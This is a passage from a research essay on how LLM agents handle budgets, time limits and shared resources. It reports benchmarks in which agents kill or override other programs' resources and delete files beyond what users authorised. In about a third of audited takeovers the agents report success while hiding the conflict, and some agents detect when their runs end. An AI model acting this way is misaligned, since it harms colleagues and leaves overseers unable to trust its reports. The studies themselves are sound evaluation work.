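| Penalty for overspending | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Rewarding only task success gives an agent no reason to save. If overspending earns no reward, the agent must succeed within budget to gain anything, but an agent that is already failing loses nothing by going over. Penalizing overspending makes an honest failure within budget better than any run that exceeds it.

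The penalty rule generally produced the agents that stayed within budget most often, but they also completed fewer tasks, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit. In the share of tasks finished within budget, it trailed the best rule at each budget by an average of 6.0 percentage points, while the rule that gave nothing for overspending trailed by 3.3. A more complicated rule, which penalized agents more when they often exceeded a particular budget and also penalized the size of the excess, trailed by 2.9.

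For the archive's shared account, the penalty may be the better choice despite its lower success rate. The agent can finish a few missed pages later, but overspending uses up credit that its colleagues were counting on.

Cutting off each training run at the limit trailed the best rule by 7.6 points. Lamb and colleagues think this is because the agent never learned from what happened after the limit. So a hard stop that protects the account in daily use may not be the best way to teach an agent restraint.

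Besides stopping sooner, some of the trained agents fit more work into each turn when they had fewer turns. Three of the trained versions of the larger model made about 1.9 app calls per turn with a budget of ten turns, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The improvement carried over to budgets that hadn't come up in training and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. But Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each type of budget, so no model had to track its tokens and turns together, as an agent with both a spending limit and a rate limit would.

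### Noticing that time has passed

If the archive's agent checks the account balance in the morning, it should check again before starting a large batch in the afternoon, because six colleagues may have spent from the account in the meantime. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise when information has gone stale, using 1,864 conversations in which an assistant looks something up and the user later asks a related question. The subjects ranged from share prices, which change in seconds, to published regulations, which hardly change.

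Cheng and colleagues gave each conversation three different delays before the last question. They asked people whether the assistant should look the information up again, and kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. Each model's score was the average of how often it checked when people wanted a check and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always checked or never checked would therefore score 50%.

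The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without any indication of the time, and none scored above 65% when every message carried a timestamp. The timestamps mostly made models check more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. Many models seem to have ignored the timestamps. The Qwen3 model that mentioned time most often in its written reasoning did so in only 16% of cases.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed examples helped a few advanced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, but not most others. Cheng and colleagues had much more success training small open models on people's choices. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do.

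This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether an agent can infer an unstated norm. Nobody told the models how long a share price or a hotel booking stays reliable, so they had to judge that from the subject. They did badly even with a clock, which showed them how long the delay was but not whether it mattered.

A clock helped more when the deadline was explicit. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar had pairs of agents, a manager and a candidate, negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute.

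When two agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest learned the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When each message also showed the seconds left, they reached one in 32%. But when the limit was five to nine messages rather than a set time, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so lack of negotiating skill can't explain the failures. Pairs working against the clock typically exchanged about seven messages, while 99% of pairs limited to five messages reached a deal.

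Agents that are shown the time left may still fail to act on it. They reached more deals when repeatedly told that the deadline was near and they should hurry than when shown the exact countdown. In a later round, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to estimate the remaining time themselves. With this instruction, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 36% of negotiations, compared with 24% when it saw the countdown, while GPT-5-mini reached a deal in 14%, slightly less than with no help. The countdown made a statistically significant difference for five of the ten model versions.

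Agents count messages better than minutes, so stating a pace in units of work may help. The archive's agent has to track both its spending and the time to follow "Spend $100 a day", but it only has to count pages to follow "Catalogue 5,000 pages, then wait until the scheduler starts you again tomorrow", and ordinary software can do that for it.

### Working for a set time

Newer agents can usually look up the time themselves. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three of them: Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex. The 222 tasks included programming, office work and automated research. They gave each agent every task three times, asking it to work for a different length of time on each attempt. The requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours across the tasks. Separately, the agents forecast how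 long tasks would take and estimated how long some finished tasks had taken.

| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in working time | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Increase in working time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical error in forecasts | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
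| Typical error in looking back, without time cues | about 2.6 times | 5.4 times | about 2.6 times |

Fable had access to a clock but still didn't keep to the requested times. It mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, so it ran over when asked to work for a short time and stopped early when asked to work for a long time. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work. On one optimisation problem, for example, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150. The difference between the models remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, so the surrounding software wasn't the main cause of it.

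An agent can finish on time and still use the time poorly. Among 158 Astra runs whose records were clear enough to classify, 14 included a command to sleep after the agent seemed to have finished, and in 74 the agent went back over earlier work. On one short question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the time was up. Scores were higher with the longest requested time than with the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks. A director who tells an agent to work all day may therefore pay for a lot of rechecking, and would often do better to specify what result counts as finished.

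Agents can also use a sense of time for purposes their principal never intended. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs.

Estimating how long finished work took is the only task where a clock almost eliminated the agents' errors. Their estimates were nearly exact when they had a tool that reported elapsed time. They were also close when the record of the run contained timestamps, with a typical error of about 7% for Sol. Without those cues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of more than five. Most of that error came from short questions, and on longer tasks the factor was 1.7.

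Agents have to forecast how long future work will take, because a clock can't show it. Each of the three agents gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median working times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Older models did worse on short tasks. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), GPT-5 predicted minutes for work that took seconds, and its median estimate was about six times too long. It also correctly picked the longer task in only 2 of 11 pairs where the harder-looking task was quicker. Garikaparthi attributes this to models having information about how long such work takes people but not about how fast their own hardware runs.

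The agents in *AgentTime* mostly overestimated how long jobs would take, while the models that Lin and colleagues tested tended to underestimate how many tokens jobs would use. An agent that made both mistakes would badly underestimate its pace of spending. For example, if it expects to spend $20 over two hours but spends $40 in one, it has predicted a pace of $10 an hour when the true pace is $40. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show that any one agent makes both errors on the same job. The archive's agent can avoid relying on either forecast if its software records the balance and the time before and after a small batch and calculates the pace from those.

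## What LLM agents do when others hold the resource and no limit is stated

An agent that tracks its spending perfectly can still take a resource its colleagues are using. Suppose a staff member's script is using most of the archive's shared request allowance when the agent is ready to start a batch, and the director didn't say in the message who should give way. Researchers have tested agents in similar situations, either alongside a program that was already running or in groups sharing one pool.

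### Taking over a resource that is already in use

*CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts one program, called the incumbent, and then gives an agent a second job that needs the same resource. In one case, the agent has to train a model on a graphics processor that another service occupies. In another, it has to book a room for eight people, but the only suitable room is booked for another team's recurring meeting.

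The agent can technically remove the incumbent, but nobody has told it whose work that is or whether it may interfere. According to Xie and colleagues, it should first try to do its job without disturbing the incumbent. If it can't, it should explain the conflict and let the user decide.

The 268 cases cover 55 kinds of resource. Most are computer resources such as disk space, memory and database connections, and 20 cases involve everyday resources such as shared cars and loyalty miles. A case qualified only if the new job succeeded when the resource was free, failed or fell short while the incumbent held it, and succeeded again after the incumbent released it. This ensured that the conflict over the resource blocked the agent, rather than a broken task.

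Xie and colleagues ran 17 models in three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), in 30 combinations. One automatic grader checked whether the new job succeeded, and another checked whether the incumbent was still healthy. A language model also read the record of each run to judge whether the agent had interfered on purpose.

In 44.5% of runs, agents finished the new job while the incumbent failed. They interfered deliberately in 57.1% of runs, which is higher partly because some attempts failed. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest takeover rate, 25.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max had the highest, 61.2%, both in Claude Code. At least one agent took over the resource in 203 of the 268 cases, so the result isn't due to a few unusual cases.

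| How the incumbent holds the resource | Example | Deliberate interference | New job done, incumbent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lock or reservation | Database write lock | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| A file or setting that anyone can overwrite | Web server configuration | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| A name or address only one program can use | Network port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Part of a limited quota | Disk space, simultaneous requests | 51.0% | 46.5% |
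| Capacity that slows down when shared | Processor time, bandwidth | 27.3% | 13.9% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the archive. An exhausted quota blocks the new job until somebody gives something up. If capacity is only slow, the agent can wait longer or reduce its own demand, which may be why it interfered about half as often in that case. The grader also counts an incumbent as unharmed if it slows down but still passes its health check, so an agent that made the archive's readers wait two seconds for every scan might be graded as having done no harm.

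### Noticing the conflict

Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they interfered in 68.5% of those, compared with 36.1% of the rest. Recognising the conflict didn't necessarily make them more likely to interfere, since an agent usually has to identify who holds the resource before it can interfere on purpose. But the figures rule out ignorance of the conflict as the main explanation for the interference.

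When agents told the user about the conflict, they still interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of runs, and stopped to let the user choose in only 19.4%.

Some agents described their actions as routine. One found a code repository locked by another process, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted the file. Another saw that the file of a live recording was growing, but called it a stale placeholder and replaced it. A third paused other people's processes because pausing seemed "less destructive" than ending them, and later resumed them. An impact penalty that counts only permanent losses would not penalize that pause. Xie and colleagues suspect that actions that look reversible are easier to justify, but they base this on individual cases and haven't counted how often it happens.

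They then told the agent that the environment was shared and asked it to avoid affecting existing work. This lowered the takeover rate by about 6 percentage points, to 38.2%. An instruction permitting the agent to stop local processes raised the rate by about 6 points. Neither instruction changed how often agents recognised the conflict, so the wording mainly affected what they did afterwards.

The average hides large differences. These are the takeover rates for quota conflicts:

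| Model and program | Asked to protect existing work | No instruction | Permitted to stop processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 3% | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 8% | 23% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 17% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 26% | 59% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 52% | 53% | 65% |

The request more than halved the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 and all four OpenAI models, but made almost no difference to GLM-5.3. One extra sentence about the six colleagues might therefore help the archive's director a lot, depending on which model the agent uses. The exact percentages are uncertain because Xie and colleagues ran most cases only once for each combination and instruction.

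A takeover does more damage if nobody hears about it. In 31.9% of the successful, deliberate takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited across three instruction conditions, the agent reported success in its final answer and mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. The rate was close to a third in each condition. The test was lenient, since even a vague remark about freeing an occupied resource counted as disclosure. Xie and colleagues call these omissions "deceptive concealment", but their definition doesn't require evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Whatever the agent intended, an archive director who is told only that 5,000 new entries are ready has no reason to check whether a colleague's job failed overnight.

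### Removing the statement of limits

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested the opposite change by removing a stated limit. They study harmless requests where the agent does more than the user authorised. In their main example, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old backup that holds the only copy of a company's production passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

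Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the request for each of 76 such scenarios, identical except that only one included a section called "Scope of consent". The table shows how often Claude Code went beyond its authority with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

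Qu and colleagues conclude that if a test states the limits, the agent can compare its actions with the text and doesn't have to infer anything. The same objection applies to experiments that tell agents their budgets.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 scenarios by hand, and they regard the increase as an upper limit. Their main benchmark has 500 scenarios that also vary the wording of the request, the files and the number of distractions. On that benchmark, GLM-4.6's rate changed by only 2.6 points depending on how explicitly the limits were stated. MiniMax-M2.7's results on the smaller set also varied with the random seed. Its rate without a stated scope was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another.

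The program running the model affected behavior more than the choice of model did. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority 27.7% of the time in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. This restraint didn't appear to reduce task completion. Across the three models used in both programs, OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, though the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect in ClashBench. The same model, given the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, made a different decision about interfering 17.9% of the time.

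### Requirements that an agent has to discover

Neither benchmark tests whether an agent looks for a norm before it acts. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter come closer to testing this with the 205 tasks on which the best model scored 48.3%. Their tasks cover four categories of unstated requirement: unstated goals, irreversible harm, privacy and accessibility. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space and expects it to spare active projects and files with no backup.

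To make the tasks hard, one language model drafted each scenario and a second, leading model attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model added complications, such as a timing constraint or a setting that depends on another, and the second model tried again. This continued until an attempt failed or the loop reached its maximum length. Human experts then checked that the requirements were reasonable and discoverable.

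The scoring is also strict, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. GPT-5.2-pro, which scored 48.3%, met 72.7% of the requirements in an average task.

When agents met some requirements but not all, they had often acted without exploring their surroundings, or had changed one setting without checking others that depended on it. An archive agent that skipped exploring would start buying catalogue entries without opening the account history. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%.

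### Many agents drawing on one pool

One agent that takes a little too much may do no visible harm. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study what happens when many assistants share a rate-limited service, each working for a different user and unable to talk to the others. They model this as a game in which agents repeatedly take from a stock that regrows, such as a forest.

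In each of 20 rounds, an agent either restrains itself or takes twice as much. If the stock is S and there are n agents, a restrained agent takes S/(2n) and a greedy one takes S/n. When c agents show restraint, the amount left is

L = S × c / (2n)

and the stock at the start of the next round is

L + 2 × L × (1 − L/k), up to a maximum of k

where k is the most the environment can hold. Suppose there are four agents and a full stock of 100. If one is greedy, it takes 25 and the others take 12.5 each, leaving 37.5. The stock then grows by 2 × 37.5 × 0.625, or 46.9, and the next round starts with 84.4.

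| Greedy agents | Taken | Left | Stock in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 84.4 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0, permanently |

The greedy agent in the second row gains 12.5 at once. If everyone then shows restraint until the stock recovers, all four agents lose about 4.4 each in later rounds because there is less to share. The greedy agent's own takings still rise by about 8.1 overall, but the group's total falls because the four losses add up to more than 12.5.

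By the same arithmetic, its later losses in a group of 64 come to less than 2% of its gain, compared with 35% in a group of four, because 63 others share the damage.

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for this game. Half of the requests called for a collective attitude and half for a selfish one, using four different words for each, such as "altruistic" for collective and "opportunistic" for selfish. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into code, so the researchers could run large groups without calling the model every round.

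In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every agent had a collective prompt. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy one another. After each set of games, a user compared results with another user chosen at random and might adopt that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had done equally well and rose to at most 73% if the other user had done better. In groups of four, the population settled at 91% of the possible welfare, with 56% of users choosing a collective attitude. In groups of 64, it settled at 15%, with 19% choosing a collective attitude.

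The experiment shows that restraint may not last if users drop the assistants that practise it. The archive's staff could face the choice of whether to drop a restrained agent if each had a personal agent and the greediest one finished first. The experiment doesn't show how an agent behaves when its principal says nothing about other people, because the selfish agents were instructed to be selfish.

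### From fishing to electricity

Most experiments on how LLM agents share a resource derive from GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately and discuss the results, and then the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Together they can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

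The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across three settings. Many smaller models ruined it in the first month. Communication reduced overuse by 21%, so agents that can't consult each other, as in the archive, have a harder task.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per setup. They confirmed that large models could sustain the lake, while small ones failed unless they got a hint to consider what would happen if everybody took too much. But the hint included the largest sustainable catch, which is the limit the agents were supposed to work out, so an agent that improves after reading it may still be unable to find such a limit alone.

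GovSim also gives every agent the same role and right to take fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) instead lets one agent claim everything that remains in the pool. An office is rarely as equal as GovSim, since an agent with the account's main access key can spend credit that its colleagues can't protect.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the archive's problem, because its agents share a resource with no stated limit and don't know when the run will end. Four copies of one model each manage an electricity supply with its own battery. Each agent has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 at night, which leaves the four 11 kWh short each night, to be drawn from a shared reserve. They are told to keep their own supply going for as long as the run lasts, and that heavy use can reduce what the reserve provides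 later. Nobody tells them to preserve the reserve, and they can't communicate.

The reserve renews itself fastest when half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only this peak rate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve almost perfectly when the peak rate was at least 11 kWh a round. When it was only 9.17 kWh, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 of 24.

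The shortfall was initially only 1.83 kWh a round, less than 0.5 kWh per agent. The agents could have covered it by switching off a little of their flexible demand. Instead, they mostly met their needs in full during the early rounds, and nearly all of the resulting shortages came in the second half.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. In a calculation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, purely self-interested players still preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents behaved more like players using 90% to 92%. At 95%, electricity ten rounds away is worth 60% as much as electricity now, and at 90% it is worth 35%. This comparison describes only the outcome, and the agents could equally have depleted the reserve because they misunderstood how it renews. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but made no significant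 difference for the other two.

If agents behaved this way in the archive, they would share the account well while credit was plentiful and overspend once it became scarce. The archive's credit is scarce from the first day and isn't replenished.

### Taking too little, and choosing the same moment

Agents can also hold back too much. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), groups of four draw on a shared buffer, and each agent has to take at least 13.75 units on average to stay solvent. In one condition, 13 of 60 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt because they took an average of 13.4. Holding back achieved nothing, because the restocking rule returned the buffer to 30 units whether or not they held back slightly. Anyone who looked only at the steady buffer might have concluded that the agents were coordinating well.

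Identical agents have another problem, even when none of them is greedy. If five departments each run a copy of the archive's agent, all five copies may work out that 3 a.m. is the quietest hour and start then. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the symmetry trap. Predicting what the others will do doesn't reliably help, because every copy makes the same prediction and responds the same way.

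Yuan and colleagues prove that when identical agents choose independently and have nothing to tell them apart, picking at random gives them the best chance of all choosing differently. Even so, five agents picking among ten night hours would all choose different hours only about 30% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). Yuan and colleagues propose using something that everybody can see, such as each agent's public role. If the departments have numbers, department one can take the first two hours, department two the next two, and so on. In GovSim without any messages, agents that divided the resource this way collected a total of 400 units, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict each other.

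### How far the results carry over

The takeover and overstepping rates don't estimate how often agents cause trouble at work. Every case in ClashBench contains a conflict, so the 44.5% rate applies only when there is one, and most office tasks may not involve a conflict. The ClashBench agents also worked in isolated test environments, where they could stop any process without approval. Many employers restrict those powers, which would prevent some takeovers. These restrictions wouldn't protect the archive's credit, though, because an agent allowed to pay for one page could pay for 150,000.

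The benchmarks also select their cases differently. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept tasks that leading models failed. Qu and colleagues required that a scripted reckless agent trigger more violations than a scripted cautious one, so their scenarios can distinguish the two kinds of behavior, but real models may not fail them. Xie and colleagues required only a genuine conflict. Low scores on Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's benchmark therefore partly reflect how its tasks were selected, unlike the takeover rate on Xie and colleagues' benchmark.

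Models have also changed, so GPT-4o's results in GovSim are now mainly of historical interest. The newer group experiments mostly used small, inexpensive models, often at low reasoning effort, so they provide little evidence about the strongest ones. ClashBench includes the most recent models of the three single-agent tests, but not GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, which differed widely in how well they kept to a requested working time. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 at finding unstated requirements, so newer models may not have solved the problem.

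### An experiment on pace

None of these experiments gives a single agent a budget without a schedule and measures how fast the agent uses the budget. ClashBench measures whether an agent takes something by force, and the energy study measures how a group uses a reserve that refills. The archive's agent could empty the account without stopping anyone's program, and it would pass both of ClashBench's graders as long as no running job failed.

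A test could use a simulated archive with a backlog of 500,000 equally useful pages, six colleagues on the same account, and a clock that software moves forward. Giving the pages equal value matters because otherwise an agent might reasonably stop after the best ones. The researchers would vary the budget and the evidence about how long earlier credits had lasted, then record the agent's spending each day. Three kinds of agent would produce different patterns:

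| Agent | $3,000, earlier credits lasted a month | $6,000, earlier credits lasted a month | $3,000, earlier credits lasted a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers a period and spreads the money | $100 a day | $200 a day | $33 a day |
| Works as fast as it can | All spent in 2.5 hours | All spent in 5 hours | All spent in 2.5 hours |
| Keeps to a fixed cautious rate | $20 a day | $20 a day | $20 a day |

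A single condition couldn't separate these explanations, because an agent that spends $100 a day might have studied the account or might default to round numbers. Only an agent that responds both when the budget changes and when the history changes is using the two together.

Each scenario should also have a second version that differs only in stating the pace, following Qu and colleagues. An agent that overspends in both versions can't keep to a pace, while one that overspends only when the pace is unstated has failed to infer it. The researchers could also check whether the agent opened the account history before its first purchase.

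Tests of this behaviour would need a standard for the right answer. One option is to show the scenarios to people who manage shared budgets, ask what range of daily spending they would accept, and drop any scenario on which they disagree. The score should penalise spending below that range as well as above it, because otherwise an agent that catalogued nothing would score well. A separate score for colleagues' refused requests would show whether an agent that kept to an acceptable pace still disrupted their work.

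The researchers should give the agent a tool to choose when it works next, after an hour, a day or a week. If the software woke it every morning, the schedule itself would suggest a daily allowance. The researchers should also run every scenario several times and in more than one agent program, given how much the program alone changed the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

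## When to ask, and what to do meanwhile

The archive's agent could ask the director how long the $3,000 credit should last. But a question takes up the director's time, and the reply may not come for a day. The agent has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption and the delay, and how to use the credit until the reply arrives.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent's evidence now gives a 0.7 probability that the credit has to last a quarter and a 0.3 probability that the director wants it used within ten days. The agent can spend fast, at $300 a day, or slowly, at about $33 a day. If it spends fast and the credit had to last, the staff have no credit for 80 days and new pages pile up, which costs the archive $1,500. If it spends slowly and the director wanted the pages within ten days, most of them come too late, which costs $600.

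| | Has to last a quarter (0.7) | Wanted within ten days (0.3) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend fast | $1,500 | $0 | $1,050 |
| Spend slowly | $0 | $600 | $180 |

Without an answer, the agent should spend slowly. A correct answer would remove the remaining expected loss of $180, so it is worth at most that much. In general, an answer is worth the amount by which it reduces the expected loss of the agent's best choice. The agent should ask if that amount is larger than the cost of asking.

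If the question takes up $20 of the director's time, the agent should ask it. If the credit were $30 and both losses were a hundred times smaller, the answer would be worth at most $1.80, and the agent should spend slowly without asking. The answer's value also depends on how unsure the agent is. It would be only $12 if the ten-day probability were 0.02, and would be highest, about $429, at a probability of 0.71, where both paces have the same expected loss.

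All this assumes that the director answers correctly. A director who skims the message might get it wrong, with probability e. An agent that follows the answer loses 1,050e dollars on average from spending fast by mistake and 180e from spending slowly by mistake, so the answer is worth 180 − 1,230e dollars. That is $57 at a 10% chance of error and nothing at about 15%. A director who gets a dozen questions a day is more likely to skim, so needless questions make the useful ones less valuable.

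### Working while the question waits

The agent can keep working while it waits for the director's reply. If it spends slowly for one day and then learns that the director wants the pages within ten days, it has $2,967 left for the other nine and can spend $330 a day instead of $300. Even if it could never catch up, one slow day out of ten would cost about $60, or $18 after multiplying by the 0.3 probability of that deadline. If the credit had to last, a fast day would do about a tenth of the $1,500 damage, which is $150, or $105 after multiplying by the 0.7 probability, and the agent couldn't get the money back.

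The agent can lose even less by choosing work that makes sense under both readings. The day's $33 covers the 1,000 new pages ($20) and about 670 of the old pages that readers request most. The agent would catalogue these pages whatever the director answers. Reading the account history and sorting the backlog cost little and are useful in either case.

If the director takes eight days to reply, the remaining $2,733 pays for about 137,000 pages, and the agent can process them all in the last two days. But an archivist who can check 10,000 entries a day would get through only 20,000 of them by the deadline. The agent should therefore estimate the effect of waiting from the speed of the slowest person or machine that has to handle its work.

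Starting slowly is a mistake if there is a hidden deadline before the answer comes. Suppose the pages are for a court hearing tomorrow morning, one fast day is enough to prepare them, and missing the hearing costs the full $600. If q is the probability of such a deadline, a slow day loses $600q on average, while a fast day loses about $150(1 − q), so the fast day is better when q is above 0.2. An agent that finds a hearing in the director's calendar may well estimate q to be higher than that. It should then do the pages for the hearing first, and try to get an answer from the director's deputy or by telephone.

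### Which gaps agents can fill

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied which missing details matter by deleting them from complete instructions. They used tasks that agents could already do at least partly, drawn from MCP-Atlas (calling a variety of online tools), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) and TheAgentCompany (a simulated office). A language model marked the details in each instruction and sorted them into four kinds: goals (what to produce), constraints (limits, thresholds or timelines), inputs (where to find the data) and context (background knowledge). An unstated horizon would count as a missing constraint.

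Pu and colleagues deleted one or two details from each task and had agents attempt it several times. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if they sometimes succeeded but the results varied, and "benign" if they succeeded in the same way every time. Then they gave five models a tool to question a simulated user who knew the deleted details. The table shows the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over the five models.

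| Kind of gap | Tasks | Unable to ask | Able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 30 | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 20 | 94% | 94% |

The low figure of 10% follows from how Pu and colleagues sorted the tasks, so the gains from asking are more informative. Questions helped greatly when agents couldn't guess the missing detail, but made no difference on average when they could.

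In MCP-Atlas, missing constraints hurt performance the most. The models solved about a third of the tasks with missing constraints without asking questions, and about 72% when they asked. When context was missing, they solved 83% without asking, though only a dozen tasks were of this kind. In the office tasks, however, agents coped better with missing constraints than with missing goals. Pu and colleagues don't separate timelines from other constraints, so the study suggests that an agent should worry about an unstated timeline but doesn't show how badly agents guess one.

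Pu and colleagues also had a language model rate how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how easily an agent could work out each detail. Both ratings are 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combine as

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A detail that an agent could find by looking around gets a guessability of 0.5, and an obvious default gets 1. In the archive, a wrong horizon could ruin the whole job, and the agent can only partly infer the right one from the account history, so the horizon gets a priority of 0.5. If the existing entries all use the same date format, the date format gets a priority of 0 and the agent shouldn't ask about it.

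In one test by Pu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the office tasks when details were deleted, but on only 19.2% when vague phrases such as "an appropriate color" replaced them. They think vague phrases lead agents to confidently make wrong assumptions, whereas missing details are easier to notice. A director who adds "at a reasonable pace" may therefore make the agent less likely to ask.

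More recent models still guess when information is missing. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 300 constructed travel requests, some of which lacked information it needed. In 15% of the incomplete requests, the model guessed a value instead of asking. A second version of the system, in which software had to trace every value back to the user's words, invented none. The archive's agent could use the same check before it records "90 days" as something the director said.

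### What needless questions cost

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, it delays the work, and too many questions make the user trust the agent less. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs, with an average of 1.73 in each of them. Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 73%, with an average of 1.10. Being able to ask raised success rates by 32 points for GPT-5.2 and 31 for Opus, so most of GPT-5.2's extra questions didn't help.

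In another test, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. The agent completed a larger share of the intermediate steps than it did when it couldn't ask (39.3%).

| What the agent learned about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
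| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Very busy, to be disturbed only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The 124 questions to the busy user added an average of 0.13 points each. The next 62, which the agent asked when it knew nothing about the user, added about 0.11 each. The 80 after that, which it asked only when the user was waiting, added 0.03 each. Differences this small could partly be chance, but the returns clearly diminish. When a director asks not to be disturbed, some useful questions also go unasked. The agent should ask first about whatever could do the most damage, which in the archive is probably the horizon.

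How an agent asks also matters. A language model graded the questions and most often marked them down for quality, usually because the agent had packed several questions into one. "Should this credit last until the end of May, or do you need the pages sooner?" is easier to answer than a list of five points about timing, formats and priorities.

The simulated user always knew the answer and gave it immediately, but a real director may not reply until tomorrow, or may never have thought about the matter. Pu and colleagues measured the gain per question but didn't assign a value to the user's time, so an agent has to set its own threshold for asking, as in the $180 calculation.

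### What the developers' rules leave open

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents with underspecified instructions should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the October version of the spec, in which minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and acting with care includes paying attention to the people affected and following social and professional norms. Emptying an account that six colleagues share has foreseeable consequences for them, so both principles count against it.

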